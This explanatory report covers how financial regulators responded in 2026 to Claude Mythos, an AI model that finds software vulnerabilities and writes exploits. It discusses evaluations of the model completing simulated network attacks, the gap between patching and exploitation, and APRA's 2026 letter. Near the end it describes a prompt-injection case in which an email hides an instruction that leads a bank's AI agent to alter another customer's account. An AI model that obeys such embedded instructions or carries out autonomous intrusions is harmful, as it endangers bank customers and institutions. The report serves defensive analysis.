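# How financial authorities in Australia, India, Spain and Italy responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

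## Claude Mythos and the authorities that responded to it

Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model made by the US company Anthropic. It is a large language model, which follows written instructions to do general work such as writing, reasoning and programming. Bank supervisors were most interested in its ability, with little human help, to search software for security flaws and write code that exploits them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to organisations it chose.

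Between 30 April and 29 May 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the Secretary of India's Department of Financial Services, the Bank of Spain and the Bank of Italy told banks to prepare for attackers with tools like Claude Mythos. US and British authorities had reacted earlier. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of several of the largest US banks within a day of the model's announcement. A week later Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, warned that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

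Experts in an article by S&P Global (2026) thought banks were especially exposed because many run on fragmented and sometimes decades-old systems. Rodríguez Fernández points out that large parts of the industry use the same operating systems, browsers and payment networks, so a single flaw could affect dozens or hundreds of institutions at once.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the vulnerability to make the system do something it should not. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an exploit to a lockpick made to fit a design flaw in a lock.

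The other terms fit this comparison too. Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same lock to a thousand office buildings, and one pin in it sits slightly too high. This flaw is the vulnerability. It does no harm until somebody cuts a tool to fit it, and that tool is the exploit. The tool opens only the front door. An intruder who wants the personnel files also needs separate tricks to get past a lift that requires a staff card and into a locked cabinet. The tool and those tricks, used in sequence, form an exploit chain, which achieves more than any of its parts. The manufacturer's replacement pin is the patch, and it protects a building only after the caretaker fits it.

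A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when attackers first use it, usually because the maker does not know of it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to respond. *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026), the part of Banco de España's spring financial stability report that deals with Mythos, uses roughly this definition. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, whether or not attackers have used it, so the thousands of zero-days it writes of are discoveries rather than attacks.

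### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It argued that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical post of the same day, that the model's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Much of the case for urgency rests on this. If the skill comes with better programming, any company that builds a strong enough programming model will produce it too, even if it doesn't want to. In late May, Anthropic's researchers expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely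 available within six to twelve months.

The company said it was withholding general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first. Its position had not changed on 22 May, when it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

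In the meantime, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. It gives organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The programme began with twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most were large technology companies, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

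### What Anthropic counted

To find the "thousands" of vulnerabilities cited in the April announcement, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers sent the most serious findings to professional security contractors, who checked them before anyone told the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program.

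The model found flaws faster than the contractors could review them, so most of the severity ratings in April were the model's own. To support these ratings, Carlini and colleagues reported a check of 198 findings, in which the contractors gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If that rate held for the rest, they wrote, Anthropic was holding reports of more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

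Outsiders could inspect very little of this, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its unpublished findings, so that anyone could later confirm that it had held them in April. It described a few patched examples in full. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which allowed a remote attacker to crash any machine running it. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

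An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May gave firmer numbers. By then, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave examples of the partners' results but no breakdown of their share. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 400 serious flaws in its own systems, and Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser.

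The open-source figures are more detailed. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). False alarms were fairly rare, but the severity ratings were less accurate than the April check had suggested. About three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. The two samples may differ in make-up, but the 62% is the better guide to the unchecked remainder, and Anthropic used it to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws from the scanning done so far.

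Anthropic had reported far fewer flaws to the maintainers who could fix them. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. The count was low partly because the usual 90-day period for producing a fix had barely begun, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement. But it also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

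A little over five months later, the proportions had hardly changed. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard as of 2 November, a count that now included findings from its other Claude models and flaws of all severity levels. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches, or about one for every eight reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* also describes this backlog and adds that Anthropic was holding back flaws it had already confirmed because there were too few people to review them. The number of patches matters most to banks, because they can install a fix only after someone has written it.

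### Tests from outside the company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, ran the main independent test of Claude Mythos. It reported the results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of its tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level exercise. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73% of the time.

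AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and did not finish.

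AISI's test networks had no defenders watching them and few of the usual protective tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulation also began with the attacker already inside. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which a large bank should have.

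In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above that trend. The estimate is uncertain for the longest tasks, since only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

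Two academic benchmarks of exploit writing appeared in the same weeks. Their results are only partly independent, because Anthropic ran its own model on the tests, although university researchers led their design. ExploitBench uses 41 already patched flaws in a browser component. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice on 21 of them. No other model in the same set-up did so on any, and the benchmark's creators verified the transcripts. On ExploitGym, which contains 898 patched flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits of the intended kind and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15, though with some standard defences switched off.

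### Marketing or capability

On 14 May the Bank of Spain wrote that the available information was limited to Anthropic's own announcements, that nobody had yet fully and independently validated the model's capabilities, and that the disclosure might partly serve as "commercial positioning" in a very competitive market. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made this blunter accusation on a podcast, though he is not a neutral source because he is chief executive of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

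The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic sells access to its models and announcing that a product is too powerful for general release also advertises it. But a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, so other evidence is needed to judge it. The Bank of Spain's remark about Anthropic's own announcements was too strong, because AISI had already published its first evaluation in April. "Not fully validated" was accurate, since AISI had tested the model on simulated networks but had not checked the thousands of flaws in real software.

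Sceptics with a technical argument mostly relied on Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest too. It gave the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage lies much more in the system that experts build around a model than in the model itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models received very detailed context, including which parts of the code to look at and hints about the problem. Recognising a flaw with that help is much easier than finding it in a large program.

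David and Gervais (2026) tested models with less help at University College London in May, for *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws that Anthropic's publications link to Mythos, and gave three other models the right file each time but no description of the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, a Claude model had one, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had none. The models usually settled on some other plausible-looking problem in the same file early in the attempt.

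This weakens the claim that any cheap model would have done as well, but it does not measure Mythos's lead, because David and Gervais did not run Mythos in their set-up and allowed each attempt far less searching than Anthropic did. The paper also identifies the Claude model as Opus 4.7, but the technical identifier it gives contains a date in May 2025 and looks like that of a model about a year older.

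The most useful review of the dispute came from the research group Epoch AI on 11 June, a little after the four warnings. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding vulnerabilities from writing exploits for them, two skills that the argument had tended to mix up. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a wide margin of error (3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

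Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. Epoch AI's best evidence for this was curl, a small data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered, which saves human reviewers' time. Overall, it concluded that the capabilities were not just hype.

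They also cleared up confusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Headlines such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* were accurate, but some of the comparisons behind them used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Even so, OpenAI had come close within weeks. This makes Mythos less unusual than Anthropic implied in its announcement, and the supervisors' worry more reasonable, since it was about the spread of such tools and not about one product.

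The best later evidence on real software is a November study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compared the large US firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers had not used, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk reads this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the money and attention that came with it, and Anthropic picked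 the firms. It also does not show whether customers, including banks, installed the patches.

Anthropic's central claim has held up for exploit writing, but its stronger form is still unsettled for finding flaws. In May there was no evidence that a model of this kind could defeat a well-defended bank, and none of these studies provides any.

### Who the authorities are

The four authorities have quite different jobs, which affects how much weight their words carry with a bank.

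APRA is Australia's prudential regulator. It supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds (called superannuation funds in Australia) and checks that they are sound enough to keep their promises to depositors, policyholders and members. It sets binding standards and can enforce them.

India's Department of Financial Services, part of the finance ministry, handles government policy on banking, insurance and pensions and manages the state's interest in public-sector banks. Its Secretary is a senior civil servant. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises banks. A warning from the Secretary therefore comes from the government rather than the bank supervisor, and the government is also the majority owner of the public-sector banks.

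The Bank of Spain and the Bank of Italy are euro area central banks that share bank supervision with the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, such as Santander in Spain and Intesa Sanpaolo in Italy, through teams that include staff from the national authorities. The two national central banks directly supervise the smaller ones. They also monitor the stability of their countries' financial systems, and much of what they wrote about Mythos is part of that work.

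Banks in Spain and Italy are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms to manage their information technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems regularly and control the risks from outside suppliers. It also puts the technology suppliers the sector depends on most under European oversight.

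DORA also requires the more important institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing, generally at least once every three years. In an ordinary penetration test, a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. In a threat-led test, the specialists first work out who would plausibly attack the particular bank and how, then imitate those attackers against its live systems without most of its security staff knowing about the test. This tests whether the bank can notice an intrusion, respond to it and recover. AISI's simulations could not test this because nobody was defending the network.

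## The time between finding a software flaw and attacking it

All four authorities worried that attackers could have a working exploit for a vulnerability before banks installed the patch that protects against it. AI speeds up work on both sides, but it helps attackers at almost every step and banks mainly at the beginning.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw in the program that handles a bank's online logins. She reports it privately to the program's maker, which confirms the flaw, writes a patch and publishes it with a notice that names the affected versions. The bank then has to work out which of its machines run those versions, test the patch on a copy of its systems, get internal approval and install it.

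An attacker can find the same flaw independently and use it as a zero-day, before a patch exists. Waiting for the patch is usually less work, because the patch changes the faulty code and anyone with both versions of the program can compare them to find it. If the new version rejects usernames longer than 256 characters, the attacker learns that the old one accepts them and can try a very long username on every bank that hasn't updated. With open-source software, the attacker doesn't need to compare programs, because the developers publish each change to the code.

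An N-day is a software flaw that is public but still unpatched on some systems. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint reports in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* that N-days made up more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years. In leaked chats, members of the BlackBasta ransomware gang discussed 65 vulnerabilities, 54 of which were already known to be in use by attackers. Criminals often use demonstration code published by researchers instead of writing their own exploits. Combined with search engines for internet-connected devices, this code lets even unskilled attackers hit large parts of the internet within hours.

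AI can do much of the attacker's remaining work: searching code for flaws, comparing versions, writing the exploit and linking several exploits into a chain. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym tests described above used flaws that makers had already patched, so they come close to measuring how well a model can attack N-days. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain that this work suits AI because each stage of an attack produces error messages, logs or other output that a model can use to check immediately whether a step has worked. They estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These figures are for computing, and a cheap model may well use it all without breaking in.

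Defenders get the same help finding flaws, but less help with the steps that follow. *Arms Race* (2026), a report on banks by the credit-rating agency Moody's, points out that the models do not supply ready-to-use fixes, so banks still have to install changes without breaking connected systems. More bug reports can even slow the work down, because someone has to check each one. An earlier Moody's report, *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026), says the developers of curl stopped paying outsiders for bug reports in January, after the share that described a real vulnerability had dropped from about 15% to 5%. The developers blamed low-quality AI submissions for the drop.

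The number of patches is rising too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten newly published critical vulnerabilities a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They note that such counts also depend on the size of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

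### Why banks patch slowly

A bank can rarely install a patch on the day it appears. Moody's found that some banks' ageing core systems, which keep accounts and record transactions, are complex and hard to change. If the maker no longer supports the software, there may be no patch.

Testing takes time because the systems depend on each other. A faulty update to one program can delay salary payments or trade settlement, so banks tend to make changes at weekends or in other agreed periods, after several people have approved them. Supervisors have encouraged this caution. *Mythos and the Myth of Zero*, an article by the network security vendor Illumio, gives the example of New York's financial regulator, which examines how banks control changes to their systems. Such rules make sense because a technical fault can disrupt core financial markets without any attacker. *Artificial Intelligence and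 Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, mentions two such failures, in the central banks' own payment systems in Britain in 2023 and the euro area in 2025.

So a bank can fully follow its patching policy and still be open to attack. SouthState Correspondent's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* therefore advises directors to ask both whether the bank is patching on time and how much risk of an attack they will tolerate during the patch cycle.

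When a supplier runs the software, the bank has to wait for the supplier to fix a flaw. In a Moody's survey of 228 banks, 94% had agreements that oblige critical suppliers to tell them promptly about incidents or vulnerabilities, but this duty does not require suppliers to fix the problem. Adrian and colleagues expect longer delays in emerging economies, where banks rely more on small suppliers for custom software.

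Some organisations do not know what they have to patch. Flashpoint thinks most large organisations would be lucky to have an accurate list of even a quarter of their equipment and software. It gives no data for this estimate, but figures from Moody's are consistent with it. *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises an April study of about 9,500 organisations that Moody's rates. Of the tenth with the most internet-facing systems, 78% had old, unpatched flaws that attackers were known to exploit, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. Australia and New Zealand had the lowest exposure of any region, which Moody's put down to strict oversight and centrally organised sharing of threat information.

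### The exposure window

The race between patching and attacking can be written as a simple formula. Let P be the number of days from the disclosure of a flaw until the bank has patched it, and E the number of days from disclosure until attackers first exploit it. The exposure window is

W = max(0, P − E)

The maximum is there because a bank that patches before the first attack has no exposure, rather than a negative amount of it.

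Moody's compared the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw in 2025, 44 days, with the median time organisations took to patch one, 87 days. The gap is 43 days. If attackers needed only 5 days, it would be 82.

A bank has many flaws to deal with at once. If ten flaws that attackers will exploit appear in its systems each month, the average number open to attack at any moment is the daily rate times the window in days. With the 43-day window, that is 10/30 × 43, or about 14. With the 82-day window it is about 27, and if AI also tripled the number of these flaws to thirty a month, it would be 82.

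In this example, more flaws do more harm than faster exploits. Even an attack on the day of disclosure would extend the window only to 87 days, while the number of flaws has no such limit. But tripling the number of flaws discovered would not necessarily triple the number that attackers use. Mosk's study of Glasswing members found that exploitation did not rise with disclosure, so the figure of 82 open flaws is closer to a bad case than to a forecast.

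Banks patch faster than the general figures suggest. Moody's puts their median patching time at 69 days. That leaves a flaw open to attack for 25 days if an exploit takes 44 days to appear, and for 64 days if it takes 5. With ten relevant flaws a month, about 8 would be open to attack at any time in the first case and about 21 in the second.

This only illustrates the mechanism, because the 44 is an average, the 87 is a median, and they come from different samples. Averages can also hide exposure. If attackers exploit half the flaws after 4 days and the other half after 84, they take 44 days on average. A bank that patches every flaw in 40 days is faster than that average, but it is still exposed to each flaw in the first half for 36 days.

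### What the published figures count

The 44-day figure for the time to exploit comes from Flashpoint, though news reports often credit it to Moody's. Other widely quoted figures are in the *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* by the security company Rapid7 and in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which presents the investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. For patching, the main source besides Moody's is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records and gives its own analysis of them in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

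Several of these sources use the public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It lists only flaws with credible evidence of real attacks.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | 44 days (average) | From public disclosure to the first known attack |
| Rapid7 | 5 days (median), 28.5 days (average) | Time until CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
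| Kutscher | −7 days (average) | From the release of the patch to the first attack |
| Moody's | 87 days (median), 69 for banks | Time until a known exploited flaw is no longer visible from the internet |
| Verizon | 43 days (median) | Time until an organisation has fully resolved a known exploited flaw |
| Abbasi | 9 days (median) | From detecting a known exploited flaw to closing it |

Mandiant's average is negative because many of the attacks it counts began before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one such case, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025. At least two groups of attackers exploited it before Microsoft released its patches in late July, and three more afterwards. Installing the patches quickly could have protected a bank only from the three later groups.

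In Rapid7's data, half of the flaws were in CISA's catalogue within 5 days, but slow cases pulled the average up to 28.5 days. Flashpoint's average of 44 days may also be much longer than the typical time, so the 5-day case in the example above is plausible. CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has attacked it, so the first attacks on these flaws came before they were listed.

Vendors' articles also use the five-day figure for a different statistic. Illumio says Verizon's 2026 report found that attackers reach mass exploitation, meaning attacks on large numbers of targets, in roughly five days. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) cites Verizon for a fall in the time to exploit from months to hours. Verizon's own key findings don't include a time to exploit. Flashpoint does describe exploitation within hours, but for cases where working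 exploit code is already public, which are the fastest attacks rather than typical ones.

The downward trend is clearer than the actual length of the interval. Flashpoint's average fell every year, from 745 days in 2020 to 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Google's fell from 63 days in 2018 to below zero. Part of Flashpoint's decline may be an artefact. Flashpoint does not say whether it groups flaws by year of disclosure. If it does, flaws from 2020 have had five years in which late attacks could raise the average, while flaws from 2025 have had about one. The IMF note uses a series from the website Zero Day Clock, which also shows much faster exploitation in recent years. The site separately reports the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure. It leaves out extreme values when it averages, but this does not correct for the shorter time that recent flaws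 have had to be attacked.

The patching figures differ for similar reasons. One vulnerability can affect thousands of machines. Abbasi counts each machine separately, so a bank that fixes most of them quickly has a short median. Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fully dealt with the flaw, which can be much longer if a few machines are forgotten. Moody's scans internet-facing systems from outside, so its figures don't cover internal networks, where banks may be slower.

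Security teams fixed more flaws in 2025 than in 2024 but fell further behind. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch. In the Qualys data, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. The number of cases grew by 78%, to 527 million, while the median time to close one stayed at 9 days.

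Verizon's data end in November 2025, so Mythos did not contribute to the increase they show in breaches through software flaws. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blamed the increase more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expected new models to make the problem worse. Kutscher likewise did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The authorities were therefore warning about a new cause of a problem that was already growing.

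Most breaches at financial firms also start with something other than a software flaw, so even perfect patching would not prevent them. Verizon found that software flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches overall but 22% in finance and insurance, where phishing accounted for another 20%.

### Patching by banks that had Mythos

Verizon's researchers wondered whether the patching data might reveal a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any patching process can go while people have to sort the flaws, approve changes and wait for an agreed time to install them. Abbasi uses this idea to argue for automatic patching, which Qualys sells. The data don't establish such a limit. The time to close a case stayed the same while the number of cases nearly doubled, which may only mean that organisations kept to their usual schedules.

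According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), published on 12 May, large US banks with access to Mythos were in some cases patching flaws within days that might previously have waited weeks. The model had found between several hundred and several thousand vulnerabilities, most of them of low or moderate severity. Banks would normally have left many of these for later, but Mythos was good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack.

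Two of Reuters' sources said the faster pace might require banks to take systems offline more often, though banks would try to limit the disruption to customers. Banks also came under pressure to replace software that its makers would soon stop supporting. The large banks shared their findings with smaller ones that had no access to Mythos.

This is the best public evidence of how banks used Mythos, but it is limited because Reuters relied mostly on unnamed people and none of the banks published their patching times from before and after they used it. These cases are also not quite comparable with the figures above, because a bank that finds a flaw in software it wrote itself can fix it without publishing a patch that attackers could study. It still has to wait for suppliers to fix flaws in their software.

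Still, the experience influenced advice to the whole industry. On 19 April, FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, wrote in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that traditional assumptions about managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold". Zafran's *Assume Every Vulnerability Will Be Exploited. FS-ISAC's Post-Mythos Mandate* (2026) quotes FS-ISAC's demand that firms cut their patching deadlines to "days, not weeks". FS-ISAC later published an *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* with lessons from members that had access to the most advanced models. It shortened the deadline to "hours or days", depending on exposure and risk.

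To speed up patching, FS-ISAC recommends automating tests, approvals and installation where possible, and putting overdue patches ahead of new products. It also advises firms to join suppliers' programmes that give customers a fix before its public release, which would let them patch before attackers can study it. For new open-source software, however, it recommends that banks wait before using it, so that flaws can be found and fixed first.

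The Dutch bank ING, which did not have Mythos, told S&P Global in May that it was also reviewing how to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it.

CISA recommends patching most known exploited flaws within 21 days, according to Sivesind. A bank that did so would be far ahead of the 69-day median, but by the formula it would still be exposed for 16 days if attackers needed 5. It would have to patch within a few days to avoid this exposure, and nobody has published figures showing that a large bank does so across all its systems.

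### Patching faster or limiting the intruder

If banks can't patch everything in time, perhaps they should focus less on patching and more on limiting how far an intruder can get. Illumio makes this argument and calls containment the only viable security strategy. The usual methods are segmentation, which divides a network into parts with tightly controlled connections between them, and zero trust, which checks every request for access, even from inside the network. Illumio sells segmentation, but Adrian and colleagues also stress controls that limit an intruder's movement, though they concede that these can be expensive and difficult to introduce.

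Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each open flaw gives attackers a 5% chance of getting in, independently of the others. The percentage is invented, but the pattern holds for other values. With 82 open flaws, the chance that attackers get in through at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸², or about 99%. Halving the number to 41 lowers the chance only to 88%, while halving 14 flaws to 7 lowers it from 51% to 30%. A bank with a large backlog therefore gains little protection from intrusion by fixing flaws somewhat faster, and may do better to spend its money on limiting the damage from each break-in.

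Containment is also the only one of the two that helps against a zero-day or with an old system that its maker no longer supports, and it can protect a bank's ability to recover. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups, and advises keeping these separate from the company's main system of user accounts.

But attackers move quickly once they are inside. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first system they broke into to another, 65% less than the year before. This is a serious problem for a bank that relies on staff to notice an alarm and cut off the affected machine, but less of a problem for a bank whose network is already segmented when the intruder arrives. The average includes only cases in which the attacker reached another system, so it measures how fast intruders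 move where a way through exists and is little evidence of how often a well-divided network stops them.

Most of the intruders CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and moved through permitted connections and trusted systems, which weakens the case for containment. A divided network has to let employees and payment programs through, and an intruder with a stolen account can look like either. Security equipment also has flaws that need patching. Flashpoint counted 52 zero-days and 37 N-days that attackers exploited in 2025 in firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar products.

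AI may also help intruders spread through a network once they are inside. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview sometimes went from a foothold in a network to control of all of it. The network's defences were weak, so the result doesn't show whether good segmentation would have stopped the model, but it does suggest that containment will come under the same pressure as patching.

Containment can also come too late. If the flaw is in the web application that shows customers their accounts, an intruder may be able to steal data or move money without going further into the network.

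Illumio is right that a bank should plan for flaws it hasn't patched, but wrong to treat containment as a substitute for patching. FS-ISAC tells banks to patch internet-facing systems first and then internal ones, and also to divide their networks so that a breach can't spread. It warns them not to assume that other protections are enough when a patch exists. No published study compares banks that invested in faster patching with banks that invested in dividing their networks, so how to split a limited budget between the two is still a matter of judgement.

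## Australia's prudential regulator writes to the industry, 30 April 2026

APRA was the first of the four authorities to act. On 30 April 2026 it sent a letter about artificial intelligence to every bank, insurer and superannuation trustee it supervises, which together hold A$9.8 trillion in assets. Therese McCarthy Hockey, one of the members who run APRA, signed the letter.

Most of APRA's (2026) letter concerns how these firms use AI themselves, and only one paragraph covers Mythos. APRA said it was talking to firms about the threat from models "such as Anthropic Mythos", and that the firms clearly recognised they needed a "step change" in their cyber practices. It added that they could use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and referred them to advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

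The press release gave Mythos more weight than the letter did. In it, APRA warned that it expected such models to make cyberattacks more likely, faster and larger in scale. APRA also made the "step change" its own demand and extended it to the management of AI risks in general. Someone who read only the release could easily think the whole letter was a response to Mythos.

### A review from before Mythos

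The letter's findings come from a review APRA carried out in late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. McCarthy Hockey said in a June 2026 speech that the review covered 11 banks, insurers and superannuation funds. She also said that the letter "leans into" Mythos, which made the message about risk and governance more urgent.

The review is therefore not evidence of how Australian banks coped with Mythos, but it does suggest that some of the country's largest financial firms were already struggling to make their security keep pace with faster attacks. It is unclear how many, because APRA named no firms and used words such as "many", "some" and "few" instead of counts. A weakness in "some" firms could have affected three of the 11 firms, or seven of them.

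### Slow patches, AI agents and unapproved tools

APRA found that firms' timetables for patching software and correcting unsafe system settings did not consistently keep up with the faster threat. Firms were using AI to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems but had difficulty fixing them as quickly as they found them, which is the problem described in the previous section.

The finding can be consistent with Moody's ranking of Australia and New Zealand as the region least exposed to old, unpatched flaws. Australian firms can be ahead of firms elsewhere and still be too slow, and APRA could ask about internal systems that Moody's could not see.

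The second weakness concerned AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Access controls determine who may open which of a bank's systems. Banks designed these controls for people, and APRA found that firms had not yet adapted them to agents.

APRA listed prompt injection among the common methods of attack. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to read customers' emails and update their records, and an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to change the phone number on another customer's account. If the agent takes the text for a command, it will use its own valid permissions to make the change. Faster patching would do little to prevent this because the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the bank's ordinary software, so the bank has to limit what the agent is allowed to do.

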